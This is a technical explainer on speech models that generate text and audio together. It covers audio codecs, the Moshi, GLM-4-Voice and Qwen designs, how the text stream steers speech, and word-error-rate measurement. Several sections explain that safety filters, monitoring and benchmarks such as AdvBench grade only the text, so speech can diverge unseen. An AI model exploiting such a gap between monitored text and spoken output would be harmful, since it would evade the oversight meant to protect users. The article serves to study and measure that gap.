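# Differences between the text and the speech of models that generate both

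## Models that write and speak at the same time

Many voice assistants run on a single model that generates text and audio together. Users hear the audio, but developers mostly log, test and filter the text. *Bug Report*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, describes a mismatch between the two on 1 June 2026 in an assistant that helps people choose device-protection plans. The log stopped after the word "I", but the user heard the voice continue for several more seconds and offer to cancel a subscription that nobody had mentioned.

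A mismatch of that kind was less likely in the first generation of voice chatbots. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) describes the original ChatGPT Voice as a chain of three models: a speech recogniser transcribed the user, a language model wrote a reply, and a speech synthesiser read the reply aloud. Engineers call such a chain a pipeline or cascade. The synthesiser could mispronounce a word, but it had only the written reply to work from, so that reply was a fairly good record of what the user heard.

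Défossez, Mazaré and colleagues (2024), in *Moshi*, aimed to solve two problems with the chain by building an early model that listens and speaks at the same time. Delays along the chain add up to several seconds, whereas people in conversation answer each other within a few hundred milliseconds. The recogniser also passes on only words, so the user's emotion, accent and surroundings never reach the language model. Newer assistants avoid both problems by using one model to take in and produce audio. This requires the model to handle sound as it handles text.

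### From sound to audio tokens

A language model predicts the next token, an item from a finite vocabulary. Written language divides easily into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A recording is harder to divide because it is a sequence of thousands of numbers per second, with no gaps to mark where one unit ends and the next begins.

A neural codec supplies the missing units. Engineers first built codecs to compress audio. *On The Landscape of Spoken Language Models* (Arora, Chang and colleagues, 2025) divides them into an encoder, a quantiser and a decoder. The encoder cuts the recording into short frames of equal length and turns each frame into a vector, a list of numbers that describes the sound. The quantiser finds the nearest vector in a learned table, the codebook, and keeps only the number of that entry, which is the audio token. The decoder turns a sequence of tokens back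 into sound.

A single codebook entry describes a voice only crudely, so many codecs use several codebooks in sequence. If *x* is the vector for a frame, the first codebook supplies the entry *e*₁ nearest to *x*, the second supplies the entry *e*₂ nearest to the remainder *x* − *e*₁, and each later codebook supplies an entry that approximates the remaining error. The sum *e*₁ + *e*₂ + … is then close to *x*. The model therefore has to predict several tokens for every frame, one from each codebook, and the first token carries most of the information.

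What the tokens preserve depends on how the codec's builders trained it. Acoustic tokens come from codecs trained to reproduce the original recording, and they keep the speaker's voice and the sound of the room. Phonetic tokens come from models that learned to represent or recognise speech. They keep mainly the sounds that make up the words, and a separate decoder has to add much of the voice. (Many papers call them "semantic tokens", a name that Arora and colleagues avoid because the tokens resemble speech sounds and carry little meaning.)

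*GLM-4-Voice* (Zeng, Du and colleagues, 2024) compares its own speech tokeniser with Mimi, the codec that Moshi uses. Mimi produces 12.5 frames a second and uses 1,100 bits a second, or 88 bits for each 80-millisecond frame. The GLM-4-Voice tokeniser, made by inserting a codebook into the middle of the speech recogniser Whisper, has the same frame rate but uses only 175 bits a second, or 14 bits a frame, enough to choose one of some 16,000 entries. When recordings were rebuilt from the tokens, a recogniser got about 8 percent of the words wrong in both cases, so a sixth of the data preserved the words about equally well. The sound rebuilt from the smaller tokens was less faithful to the original recording, though, by the measure of similarity used in the paper. The two systems also have different decoders, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the tokens, but it does suggest that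 much of a codec's output has nothing to do with wording. Some codecs mix the two approaches. Mimi's builders, for example, trained its first codebook to carry phonetic content and left acoustic detail to the others.

### Why the models also write

In principle a model could learn to converse from audio tokens alone, and early researchers tried this. Their models learned vocabulary and grammar from raw speech, but Défossez and colleagues describe the models' factual knowledge and reasoning as poor to nonexistent. Zeng and colleagues point out that recorded speech is scarce compared with online text. Speech also takes more tokens to encode the same sentence. *Which Speech Representation Better Matches Text-Native Reasoning?* (2026) puts English read aloud at about 3.3 text tokens a second. A common kind of speech tokeniser produces 50 tokens a second, about fifteen times as many for the same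 words.

Developers therefore start from a language model that has already learned from text, and train it to generate text tokens (the text stream) along with its audio tokens. Défossez and colleagues named theirs the "Inner Monologue", and found that predicting text just ahead of the matching audio made the speech longer, more coherent and more factually accurate. Arora and colleagues mention that the text stream also lets engineers judge the content of an answer separately from the quality of the voice during development. Much of the testing of speech models depends on judging the two separately.

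It helps to see how loosely the two outputs are joined. Chen, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *WavAlign*, write the probability of a whole reply to an input *x* in a form that fits every current design:

log P(text, speech | *x*) = Σ log P(each text token | its context) + Σ log P(each speech token | its context)

No term in this sum compares the words in the text with the words in the speech. The two agree because the context of a speech token includes some of the text, and because the training data pairs recordings with their transcripts. The model has learned this agreement, which can fail as other learned behaviour does. Designs differ in what the context includes, and Chen and colleagues distinguish three.

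### Interleaved, parallel and Thinker–Talker designs

In interleaved generation, text tokens and audio tokens alternate in one sequence, so each can influence everything after it. GLM-4-Voice writes 13 text tokens, then 26 audio tokens (about two seconds of sound), then 13 more text tokens. Zeng and colleagues chose this ratio to keep the text ahead of the audio, since audio tokens without the matching text would lack the context they need. The text usually runs out first. *dots.tts Technical Report* (2026) describes a speech synthesiser built to follow a chatbot's text as it arrives. Its text and audio alternate one for one until a marker ends the text, and then the audio continues alone until the sentence is finished. This pattern is typical, so a stretch of sound with no text beside it is part of normal operation. Current interleaved models include Step-Audio 2 mini, which Deng, Li and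 colleagues use as their example in *CoSTA* (2026), and MiniCPM-o 4.5, which came out in February 2026 and appears in a survey of models in *TiCo* (2026).

In parallel generation, the model predicts a text token and the audio tokens for one frame at each time step. Because the text is much shorter than the audio, the model fills the gaps in the text stream with padding. In most designs, the text runs slightly ahead of the audio. In *Quantifying the Generation Modality Gap in Speech-Text Language Models* (2026), the text leads the speech by a fixed number of frames rather than being aligned word by word. The model in *How Should LLMs Listen While Speaking?* (2026) starts its audio only after a set number of text tokens and produces several audio tokens per step to narrow the difference in length. Moshi is the best-known parallel model, and PersonaPlex (January 2026) follows its architecture.

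A Thinker–Talker model has two modules that run at the same time. The Thinker writes the reply, and the Talker turns it into audio tokens as it is written. This resembles the last two stages of a pipeline, but the Talker receives more than the text. In *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026), it also receives the earlier conversation and the Thinker's internal representations of audio and visual input, and it adjusts rhythm, loudness and emotion accordingly. The same sentence can therefore sound different in different conversations. *XBot-Omni* (November 2026), a model for robots, adopts this speech design.

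The categories overlap in practice. Qwen3.5-Omni's predecessor fed text and speech to its Talker on two tracks. The new Talker interleaves them, and at any point in the reply, the ratio of speech tokens to text tokens so far may not exceed the ratio for the whole reply. The Qwen team introduced this rule to reduce skipped words, wrong pronunciations and ambiguous readings of numbers, all of which it had evidently encountered. GPT‑Live is the most widely used voice assistant, but OpenAI did not disclose its arrangement in the July 2026 announcement.

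### What "the transcript" can mean

People who work with these systems use "transcript" for several different texts, so the meaning of "the transcript was safe" depends on which text they have in mind.

The model generates the text stream along with its audio, either before or during the speech, and the text influences the speech. The text is not a transcript made by listening to the audio.

A spoken transcript is the text that a separate speech recogniser produces from the finished audio. *TiCo* studies a model that keeps its spoken answers to a requested length. The model writes time marks into its text stream, such as a mark for 7.2 seconds, and the researchers ran a recogniser over the audio to find out when the neighbouring words were actually spoken. The marks were off by about three seconds on average, which the text stream alone could not have revealed. Recognisers also make errors,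 and can transcribe a word that the voice never produced.

The logged text is whatever an application displays or stores, and it may come from either of the others. AWS's *Event flow sequence* lists two assistant transcripts for each reply of Amazon's speech model Nova 2 Sonic, a "speculative" one that arrives before the audio and a "final" one that arrives after it. For the earlier Nova Sonic, AWS's *Output events* defines the final version as a transcription of what was actually spoken, and the service sends it even when the user interrupts. A developer who saves the speculative text may therefore have a different record of the same call from one who saves the final text.

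The logged text can also be wrong when the speech is fine. In another post on OpenAI's forum, *[BUG] Realtime API*, a developer reports finding 14 logged replies that contained unrelated material, including program code and data from a role-playing game. The three users affected did not react to any of it, so the developer concluded that they had probably heard normal answers. The post includes no recording to confirm this. The case is still a reason for caution with reports like the one about the protection plans, because a difference between the log and the audio does not show whether the model's own text stream contained the missing words.

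### Different words, or the same words spoken differently

Speech can differ from the text stream in wording or delivery. When the wording differs, the audio omits, adds or changes words. In the forum thread *Realtime API with web sockets skips words*, a user asked OpenAI's gpt-realtime to count down slowly from ten. If the pauses were long enough, the voice skipped numbers that often appeared in the transcript. The user could not reproduce this in three earlier preview models.

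Text and speech differ in delivery when the words match but the tone, stress, voice or accompanying sounds change what they convey. Sarcasm is the standard example. A model may write "That was a clever thing to do" and speak it as a compliment or as an insult. Arora and colleagues say that a model must detect sarcasm in its user's voice, where intonation can reverse the plain meaning of the words. The model's own intonation can do the same. A speech recogniser would produce identical transcripts for the compliment and the insult, so comparing texts can find differences in wording but will miss those in delivery.

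### Why developers rely on the text

Developers would like safe behaviour in text to carry over to speech, because most of what they know about making models safe concerns text. The language model inside a speech model may already have learned to decline dangerous requests, often through preference optimisation. In this method, developers collect pairs of replies to the same prompt, mark the better reply in each pair, and adjust the model to make that reply more likely relative to the other. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common form, uses pairs fixed in advance, whereas other methods score new replies that the model generates during training.

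Developers already have filters and review teams for text, which is also much shorter than audio. Building the same checks for sound would take a lot of work, and the results would be less certain. Chen and colleagues found that automated judges agreed with human listeners more closely, and more consistently, about the content of a spoken reply than about how it sounded. The size of the audience makes reusing the text systems attractive, since OpenAI says more than 150 million people a week talk to ChatGPT through features such as Voice and Dictation. OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) states that the monitoring, review and enforcement systems for its text models also cover GPT‑Live, with some new safeguards specific to voice.

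Public tests also tend to grade a model's text rather than its speech. VoiceBench, a widely used collection of tests for voice assistants, includes AdvBench, a set of harmful requests that a model should refuse. Chen and colleagues note that the official procedure grades the model's text output. A good AdvBench score is therefore evidence that the model wrote refusals, but the procedure does not grade the audio a user would hear.

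## How the text stream guides the audio

A model that writes a refusal will usually also speak it, because it predicts its audio tokens partly from its text. How reliably this happens depends on what else the model uses to predict the audio tokens, how early the text arrives, and how closely text and sound matched in the training data. This section starts with Moshi because Défossez and colleagues published its prediction order and training details.

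### One frame of Moshi

Moshi works in frames of 80 milliseconds and handles three streams in each: its own text, its own audio and the user's audio. Each frame has 17 tokens, with one text token for Moshi and eight audio tokens for each speaker, one from each of Mimi's codebooks.

Moshi generates each frame with two networks. The larger one, the Temporal Transformer, started out as a text language model called Helium. It condenses the tokens of all earlier frames into one vector, from which Moshi picks the next text token. A much smaller network, the Depth Transformer, uses that vector and the new text token to pick the first audio token, which carries the phonetic content. It then picks seven acoustic tokens one at a time, taking into account the ones already picked. These seven belong to the previous frame, because a short delay made the speech more stable. Moshi also predicts the user's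 audio tokens, but in a live conversation the software discards these predictions and uses the tokens from the microphone.

In English conversation, padding makes up about 65 percent of the text stream. A word that lasts half a second covers about six frames. If the word consists of two text tokens, they occupy the first two frames, ordinary padding occupies the next three, and a special end-of-padding token occupies the last, just before the next word. An operator can use this token to steer the voice through the text, since forcing Moshi to produce it makes Moshi start talking immediately.

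### Why the text influences the audio but does not fix it

The order of predictions can be written as a formula. Let *w*ₛ be the text token in frame *s*, let *a*ₛ,₁ to *a*ₛ,₈ be the audio tokens Moshi produces in that frame, and let *H*ₛ be everything from earlier frames, including the user's speech. Then

P(text, audio) = ∏ₛ [ P(*w*ₛ | *H*ₛ) × ∏ₖ P(*a*ₛ,ₖ | *H*ₛ, *w*ₛ, *a*ₛ,₁, …, *a*ₛ,ₖ₋₁) ]

Every audio term is conditioned on the text token *w*ₛ, so a different text token changes the probability of every sound in the frame. The network converts its scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which gives every codebook entry a probability above zero. Any sequence of sounds therefore remains possible with any text, though most are extremely unlikely.

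The audio also influences the text, because *H*ₛ contains Moshi's earlier audio. A word that Moshi has spoken wrongly becomes part of the context for the text that follows.

*An LLM Is All You Need* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that listens while it speaks and has a true constraint on its text. A small program keeps track of whose turn it is. While the assistant is silent, the program allows only two text tokens, one for staying silent and one for starting to speak. It sets the scores of all the others to minus infinity, which makes their probability exactly zero, so the assistant cannot write a word out of turn. Neither this system nor Moshi has a similar rule to make the sounds match the words. Such a rule would be hard to write because the program would have to recognise a word from its first few audio tokens to block the wrong ones.

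### What Moshi's training rewards

Without a constraint, the match between text and speech has to come from training. For each frame, Moshi's training loss is

CE(text token) + Σₖ αₖ CE(audio token *k*) / Σₖ αₖ

where CE, the cross-entropy, is a penalty that grows as the model gives less probability to the correct token. The text token counts as much as all the audio tokens together. Among the audio tokens, αₖ is 100 for a phonetic token and 1 for an acoustic token, so the phonetic tokens account for about 93 percent of the audio weight. In pretraining, Défossez and colleagues also halved the weight of padding, which would otherwise have dominated the text term.

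The correct tokens come from a recording and its transcript, so training penalises Moshi for departing from the recording but adds no penalty for contradicting its own text. The speech recogniser Whisper produced the transcripts for the 7 million hours of audio used in pretraining. Where Whisper transcribed a word incorrectly, Moshi presumably learned from text that did not match the audio.

During pretraining, Défossez and colleagues also hid text tokens with a probability of 30 percent, so Moshi sometimes had to predict speech from earlier speech. They shifted the text against the audio by a random amount of up to 0.6 seconds in either direction, so when the text ran late, Moshi had to produce the sound of a word before the word itself appeared. The later stages of training fixed the shift at zero. Because of these two choices, Moshi's audio probably depends on its text less strictly than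 a speech synthesiser's does. The published comparisons do not isolate this effect, so its size is unknown.

The delay between the streams also affects which one determines the content. If the audio runs ahead, the text has to match what has already been said and the model becomes a speech recogniser, whereas if the text runs ahead, the audio has to match the text and the model becomes a synthesiser. Défossez and colleagues built both from the same architecture, loss and training data by changing the delay, and their synthesiser kept the audio two seconds behind the text. The conversational Moshi is between the two, because the text token in each frame comes before the audio by only one step of the calculation. Moshi therefore has to begin pronouncing a three-token word when it has generated only the first text token.

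Even so, the text stream makes a large difference to the speech. Défossez and colleagues gave versions of the model three seconds of speech to continue, transcribed the results with Whisper, and used a small separate language model to score how predictable the transcripts were. Adding the text stream lowered the average negative log-likelihood, which is lower for more predictable language, from 3.65 to 2.77. The average transcript also grew from 602 to 1,920 characters, which also suggests an improvement because weak models tend to fall silent. All the other changes in the same series of tests had together lowered the negative log-likelihood only from 4.36 to 3.65.

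With one extra token per frame, accuracy on spoken questions also rose from 9.2 to 26.6 percent on Web Questions, from 21.0 to 62.3 percent on LlaMA-Questions and from 7.3 to 22.8 percent on TriviaQA. These strong results reflect the quality of the speech, not whether it matches the text. A model that wrote one sensible sentence and spoke a different one would also do well on the transcript test. Some of the gain may also come from the shared network learning more about language by predicting text.

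### Predicting text and speech independently

Some parallel models have an even looser connection within each step. Mitsui, Mitsuda and colleagues (2024), in *PSLM*, built a Japanese question-answering model with one text stream and one speech stream. At each step, the model adds together the representations of the latest text token and the latest speech token, processes the sum, and passes the result to two output layers. It then samples the next text token and the next speech token independently:

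P(*w*ₛ, *a*ₛ | *H*ₛ) = P(*w*ₛ | *H*ₛ) × P(*a*ₛ | *H*ₛ)

Unlike in Moshi, each speech token depends only on text from earlier steps, not on the text token from the same step. The speech can still follow the text because the model writes much faster than it speaks. It produces 50 speech tokens a second, with one text token alongside each until the text is complete, after which padding fills the text stream. An answer of 40 text tokens is finished after 0.8 seconds of audio, and the model generates the rest of the speech with the whole answer in its context.

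Mitsui and colleagues compared the text with a recogniser's transcript of the speech on 396 questions. The character error rate, used for Japanese in place of a word error rate, was 5.25 percent. It was 6.28 percent for a version that wrote the whole answer before speaking, and 7.35 percent for the reference answers read by an ordinary synthesiser. All three figures include recogniser errors, so the small differences between them matter less than the fact that independent sampling did not visibly raise the error rate.

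In an earlier, less successful attempt, the same team alternated each text token with its matching speech tokens, and the model often mispronounced words. They explain that in some languages a character's pronunciation depends on the characters after it, so the model needs some of the upcoming text. Close alignment between text and sound can thus make the speech less accurate if the model receives the text only just in time to speak it.

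### When speech feeds back into the text

GLM-4-Voice avoids that problem by alternating in larger blocks. Zeng and colleagues begin from an ideal procedure in two stages, in which the model writes its complete answer to the spoken question and then speaks it, using both the question and the answer. The user would have to wait for the whole text, however, so the model produces 13 text tokens and 26 speech tokens in turn. If *T*ᵦ and *S*ᵦ are the text and speech in block *b*, and *Q* is the question, the probability of the reply is

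∏ᵦ P(*T*ᵦ | *Q*, earlier text and speech) × P(*S*ᵦ | *Q*, *T*ᵦ, earlier text and speech)

In the two-stage procedure, speech could not affect the text because the text was finished before the speech began. With alternating blocks, the first 13 text tokens are still independent of the speech, but every later block of text follows some of it. An error in the first two seconds of audio can therefore change what the model writes next. The later text might correct the error, continue from it or ignore it, and the formula does not make any of these more likely than the others. The same is true of other interleaved models, such as Step-Audio 2 mini.

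The text also gets further ahead of the speech with each block. At roughly 3.3 text tokens per second of English speech, a block's 13 text tokens cover about four seconds, while its 26 speech tokens last about two. After five blocks, the text is about ten seconds ahead. By then the model has to identify the next word to speak within a long stretch of unspoken text. No marker shows which word that is, so the model learns to identify it from examples.

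Another weakness of a single sequence is that the model can produce the wrong kind of token. In Mitsui and colleagues' tests, the version that generated text first and speech afterwards failed on 12.1 percent of questions, either because the reply never ended or because speech tokens appeared in the text or text tokens in the speech. The parallel version failed on 5.1 percent, and Mitsui and colleagues suggest that giving each stream its own output helped.

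### What the Talker reads

In a Thinker–Talker model, how strongly the text guides the audio depends on what the Thinker passes to the Talker. The Qwen team has changed this input between versions.

In Qwen2.5-Omni, the Talker receives both the text tokens that the Thinker has chosen and the Thinker's hidden states, the vectors inside the network from which it chose them. *Qwen2.5-Omni Technical Report* (2025) explains that the hidden states carry hints about the tone of the coming sentence, which the Talker needs because it starts speaking before the text is complete. But the hidden states mainly represent meaning, so words with similar meanings, such as "sofa" and "couch", can have similar vectors even when they sound nothing alike. The Talker could confuse such words without the tokens to identify the right one. It learns from data to move through the text in order, without labels for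 when each word occurs.

According to *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* (2025), Qwen3-Omni's Talker receives the text tokens as they arrive, the earlier conversation, and the Thinker's representations of sound and images. It no longer receives the hidden states for text. The Qwen team argues that text tokens and their vector representations hold effectively the same information, whereas the representations of sound are needed for tasks such as keeping a speaker's voice and rhythm in translation. The change also lets outside software, such as a safety filter, edit the Thinker's text before the Talker speaks it.

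The first argument is hard to reconcile with the earlier report's claim that hidden states are useful because they anticipate a tone that the tokens do not yet show. A token also omits the alternatives that the Thinker could have generated. Losing this information, though, helps keep the speech consistent with the text. Suppose a filter replaces a dangerous sentence with a refusal. An older Talker might still receive hidden states that the Thinker computed for the original sentence, while a newer Talker would receive only the refusal as its text. The newer Talker would still receive the conversation and the representations of the user's audio, which could in principle affect its wording as well as its tone.

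Chen, He and colleagues went further and passed only tokens between the two modules. They trained the Talker separately, on recordings and transcripts, and turned off its access to the user's audio. It receives only the Thinker's text and a short sample of the voice it should use. Any wrong words must therefore arise in the step from text to speech, which makes the system useful for studying that step.

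### Closer ties between text and speech

Developers have tried several ways to strengthen the connection between the text and the audio. *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* describes one called Adaptive Rate Interleave Alignment (ARIA). Under this rule, at any point in a reply, the ratio of speech tokens to text tokens generated so far cannot exceed the ratio for the whole reply.

For example, a reply with four text tokens (T) and six speech tokens (S) has a speech-to-text ratio of 6/4, or 1.5. After the first text token, the Talker may produce one speech token but not two, because 2/1 is more than 1.5. The total allowed rises to three speech tokens after the second text token, four after the third, and six after the fourth. The order T S T S S T S T S S follows the rule, while an order that begins T S S breaks it at the third token.

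The order T T T T S S S S S S also follows the rule, because ARIA keeps the speech from getting ahead of the text but doesn't limit how far ahead the text can be. The rule counts tokens without regard to the words they represent, so a Talker could follow it and still produce the wrong words. But it does prevent a Talker from running out of text and having to generate speech without it, which may be how the rule reduces errors.

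*TASTE2* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) links text and audio more directly. Its model produces exactly one audio vector for each text token. It predicts the text token first and then the vector, which describes how that piece of text should sound. The language model predicts the vector directly instead of choosing codebook entries. Because each vector shares a position with its text token, the audio does not lengthen the sequence. A second network takes the pairs in groups of five and produces 15 speech units for each group, or 0.6 seconds of audio, and further networks turn the units into sound. The main aim was to keep long runs of audio tokens from harming the language model's abilities.

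Unlike an interleaved model, the language model in this design cannot add a stretch of audio without accompanying text. It could still attach a vector for the wrong sound to a token, and the second network, which also learned its task from examples, could still produce the wrong sound from a correct pair. The pairing helps when a user interrupts, because the software adds a pair to the conversation history only after delivering its audio. The history therefore leaves out text that the user never had a chance to hear.

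*FLM-Audio* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2026) takes the opposite approach and relaxes the alignment. The model uses the same frames as Moshi but writes each sentence without a break, then fills the text stream with "wait" tokens until the speech catches up. In training, the text starts two frames before the speech. A 14-token sentence takes 14 frames (1.1 seconds) to write and about four seconds to say, so the model writes the last word about three seconds before the user hears it. Yao and colleagues argue that Moshi's padding breaks up sentences and weakens the language model. Their method also needs only the start and end times of sentences, so errors in the timing of single words cannot affect the training data.

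To test the idea, they trained a version with Moshi-like alignment on 5 percent of their data and compared it with their own. The unbroken text gave better results in speech recognition, with an error rate of 18.2 percent against 22.3, and on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings for short passages, with a score of 61.6 percent against 58.3. Neither test involves speaking, so the comparison does not show which method makes the voice follow the text more closely. In a more relevant test, of reading aloud, the finished model had a word error rate (the number of wrong, missing and added words relative to the length of the text) of 2.95 percent in English and 2.10 percent in Chinese, close to GLM-4-Voice's 2.91 and 2.10. A model can evidently read accurately without timing labels for each word, at least when it receives the text in advance.

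### How far ahead the text needs to be

Two studies from 2026 varied the distance between text and audio and measured the effect on the words. In *F-Actor*, Züfle, Klejch and colleagues (2026) adapted a small language model to hold spoken conversations, let two copies talk to each other, and compared each text stream with a speech recogniser's transcript of the audio. They tried delays of zero, one and two 80-millisecond frames between text and audio. They also tried padding the text either after each word, as in Moshi, or only after each complete utterance, much as in FLM-Audio.

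| Delay of the audio | Word error rate, padding after each utterance | Word error rate, padding after each word |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.19% | 33.40% |
| One frame | 17.35% | 19.53% |
| Two frames | 15.18% | 8.35% |

Züfle and colleagues report that the error fell from over 23 percent to about 7.2 percent, and credit this to word-level alignment together with the two-frame delay. The 7.2 percent figure comes from a version that also lacks the input describing the speaker's voice. With that input, the best result in the table is 8.35 percent. The original dialogues in the test set scored 4.5 percent, which indicates roughly how much error remains even when a conventional synthesiser generates the audio from a script.

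The table also shows that word-level alignment helps only when the text runs ahead of the audio. With no delay, it gave the worst result of all. This is probably because the model predicts a frame's text token and audio tokens from the same internal state, so the audio cannot depend on that frame's text token. When the text is spread out word by word, the model has to start speaking each word before it can use any of that word's text. Text that runs on without breaks soon gets ahead on its own, so the delay matters less. Once the delay is long enough, word-level alignment probably helps because each word's text stays close to its sound, so the model does not have to keep track of its place.

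Training data also limited how closely the audio followed the text. Züfle and colleagues used synthetic conversations in which the synthesiser had sometimes strayed from the script. They removed the mismatched conversations, which left 74.4 percent of the training set. The model still mispronounced some rare words that it wrote correctly. Raising the sampling temperature, which makes less likely tokens more frequent, made the conversations livelier but increased the word error rate.

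Chen, He and colleagues tested the effect of the lead more cleanly by training four Talkers that differed only in whether each word's text arrived zero, two, four or six frames before its sound. They had each Talker read 150 dialogues that were not in its training data, and compared a speech recogniser's transcript with the text. The Talker with no lead had almost four times the word error rate of the Talker with a four-frame lead. The difference was 19.9 percentage points, which implies rates of roughly 27 and 7 percent. A two-frame lead removed most of the difference, and six frames were no better than four.

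Without a lead, the Talker still produced a word for nearly every word in the text, but often the wrong one. Substitutions made up about two thirds of the extra errors and insertions most of the rest, while omissions hardly changed. Someone who relies on the text may miss substitutions because the audio can still have a normal length and rhythm, whereas a missing sentence might make the audio too short for its text.

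These figures do not apply directly to Moshi, although it also runs with no delay between text and audio. In Moshi, the network that chooses the text also guides the audio, so the network's internal state may already contain a good guess at the rest of the word, while the separate Talker has only the tokens it has received. But F-Actor also generates text and audio from one network, and it did badly with no delay, so Moshi would need to be tested separately.

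A sufficient lead does not remove every error. Chen, He and colleagues chose a Talker with a lead of three frames for their complete system, and its word error rate was 8.8 percent in one run and 10.3 percent in another with the same inputs. Part of that is an artefact, because the reference texts ran some words together at the boundaries between utterances. The team had discarded training recordings whose transcripts matched poorly, and had excluded any voiced sound before the first word from the loss so that the Talker would not learn to make sounds without text. An earlier version made such sounds in 3.6 percent of its outputs, and the new one made none.

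Sampling settings could still make the voice diverge from the text. When the team lowered the temperature for the first audio token from 0.8 to 0.5, 8 to 11 percent of their demonstration conversations fell silent after the first few turns. Lowering the temperature increases the chance of sampling the most probable tokens, and after a silence these are often tokens for more silence.

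## Measuring whether the speech matches the text

The error rates for F-Actor, and for the Talkers that Chen, He and colleagues trained, came from a speech recognition test whose score is easy to calculate but harder to interpret. Engineers designed the test to measure how well a recogniser transcribes a person. To apply it to a speech model, researchers treat the model's text as correct and the recogniser's transcript as a record of what the model said.

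### How the test works

The tester first saves the text stream and removes everything the model should not say aloud, such as padding and timestamps. A separate speech recogniser then transcribes the audio without access to the text stream.

The next step, normalisation, removes differences that nobody can hear. *Latency, Speech Recognition and Turn-Taking in Voice Agents for Spanish Phone Negotiation* (2026) uses the test in its original form, to measure how well phone agents transcribed their callers. Its normalisation rules, which are typical, convert text to lower case, remove punctuation and accents (except in "ñ"), and treat a number in words as equal to the same number in digits.

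A program then aligns the two texts by finding the smallest number of changes that turns the text stream into the spoken transcript. A change can be a substitution (S), where one word replaces another, a deletion (D), where a word from the text is missing, or an insertion (I), where the transcript has an extra word. Let E(*i*, *j*) be the smallest number of changes between the first *i* words of the text and the first *j* words of the transcript. The program starts from E(*i*, 0) = *i* and E(0, *j*) = *j*, and fills in the rest with

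E(*i*, *j*) = min[ E(*i* − 1, *j*) + 1, E(*i*, *j* − 1) + 1, E(*i* − 1, *j* − 1) + *c* ]

where *c* is 0 if word *i* of the text matches word *j* of the transcript and 1 if it does not. The three options are a deletion, an insertion, and a match or substitution. The final entry is the total number of errors, and dividing it by N, the number of words in the text stream, gives the word error rate:

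WER = (S + D + I) / N

Suppose a model writes "Do not take more than two tablets in any one day", which has 11 words, and the voice drops "not". The transcript has one deletion, so the WER is 1/11, or 9.1 percent, and the advice is reversed. Other small differences give similar scores:

| Spoken transcript | Errors | WER | Effect on the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do take more than two tablets in any one day | 1 deletion | 9.1% | Reversed |
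| Do not take more than ten tablets in any one day | 1 substitution | 9.1% | Five times the limit |
| Do not take more than 2 tablets in any one day | 1 substitution, unless normalised | 9.1% | None |
| Do not take more than two tablets in any day | 1 deletion | 9.1% | None |
| Um, so, do not take more than two tablets in any one day | 2 insertions | 18.2% | None |

A harmless hesitation gets the highest score. Normalisation would remove the error in the third row, but no spelling rule can distinguish the first row from the fourth. *Qualitative Evaluation of Language Model Rescoring in Automatic Speech Recognition* (2026) points out that WER by definition gives every error the same importance, which also matters when developers use it as a training signal.

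WER can exceed 100 percent, because the number of insertions has no limit. In the call about protection plans, the log stopped after "I". If the voice went on for another 20 words, the WER for that reply would be 2,000 percent. That reply would dominate an average of the rates for separate replies. Many researchers instead add up the errors in all replies and divide by the total number of words. Among 10,000 words of otherwise perfect speech, the same reply would raise the WER calculated this way by only 0.2 percentage points.

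### What distorts the score

Recognisers make mistakes even when the speech is perfect, so a model that said every word correctly would usually still have a WER above zero. *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026) gives an idea of how large this error is for dictation. In quiet English recordings, a version of Whisper got 3.2 percent of the words wrong, missed 2.2 percent and added 2.9 percent, for a total of 8.3 percent. The total for Google's Gemini was 6.9 percent. The speakers may actually have said some of the added words, because the reference was a script and people do not always keep to one.

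An obvious way to correct for the recogniser's own errors is to subtract its WER on human recordings, but this can understate the synthesiser's errors if the synthetic voice is easier to recognise. *Data Augmentation for Spoken Grammatical Error Correction* (2025) uses this correction to judge synthetic speech. The recogniser's WER was 8.3 percent on the original recordings and 12.0 percent on speech from the synthesiser F5-TTS, a difference of 3.7 points. Insertions rose from 1.4 to 8.7 percent, mostly because F5-TTS had put a few words from its voice sample at the start of the audio. Substitutions fell from 5.1 to 2.2 percent, probably because the synthetic voice was easier to recognise, so the total rose only about half as much as insertions did. A better baseline is an ordinary synthesiser reading the same texts, as in the Japanese tests by Mitsui and colleagues, although that synthesiser's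 own mistakes then become part of the baseline.

A recogniser can also correct an error in the speech. *Evaluating ASR robustness to spontaneous speech errors* (2025) considers a speaker who says "Dad" but means "Mom". The recogniser may write the word the speaker said, the word the speaker meant, or a likely alternative such as "Tom", and developers can tune it towards either of the first two. The correction may be welcome in dictation, but in a test of whether speech matches text it can hide the error the tester is looking for, because the text stream contains the intended word.

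Recognisers sometimes invent words as well. Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond WER*, added noise to recordings of simulated medical consultations and transcribed them with Whisper-large-v3. In one example, a patient mentioned an ache in the right ankle, and the transcript of the noisy version added a question about blood in the stool and a statement that the patient took metformin. Garbled sounds in a speech model's audio could plausibly cause similar inventions, even without a clinic's background noise. Because recognisers can both hide errors and create them, the measured WER can be higher or lower than the real one. It helps to use a second recogniser with different training, and even more to listen to the passages where the two disagree.

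Numbers and names can be counted as errors even when the speech is correct, because people write them in several ways. *MGM-Omni* (2025) gives the example of "5%", which a recogniser may write as "five percent". Its method has GPT-5 rewrite the reference as someone would say it, calculates the WER against both versions, and keeps the lower score, which prevents many false alarms. Normalisation can also hide real errors. If a program removes punctuation before it interprets numbers, "1.5 mg" and "15 mg" both become "15 mg".

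Interruptions create a different kind of error, because the text usually runs ahead of the voice and may contain words that were never spoken. If a model has written 40 words and the user interrupts after it has spoken 15, the test counts 25 deletions and reports a WER of 62.5 percent, even if all 15 words were spoken correctly. Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues (2026), in *EVA-Bench*, encountered this problem in simulated customer calls. They mark interrupted turns so that an automated judge does not penalise the missing words, but for some systems the log contains the text sent to the synthesiser rather than the audio played, so the exact cut-off is unknown. When they checked a sample of the judge's decisions by hand, the false alarms were concentrated around interruptions and rapid changes of speaker.

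### Results from three benchmarks

In *TELEVAL*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) report agreement between text and speech as a separate score. Their benchmark covers mainly Chinese conversation, with some questions in English. They transcribed the English speech with Whisper-large-v3 and the Chinese with Paraformer-zh, then normalised the transcripts and the text in the same way. They define speech–text consistency as 1 − WER for English and 1 − CER (character error rate) for Chinese.

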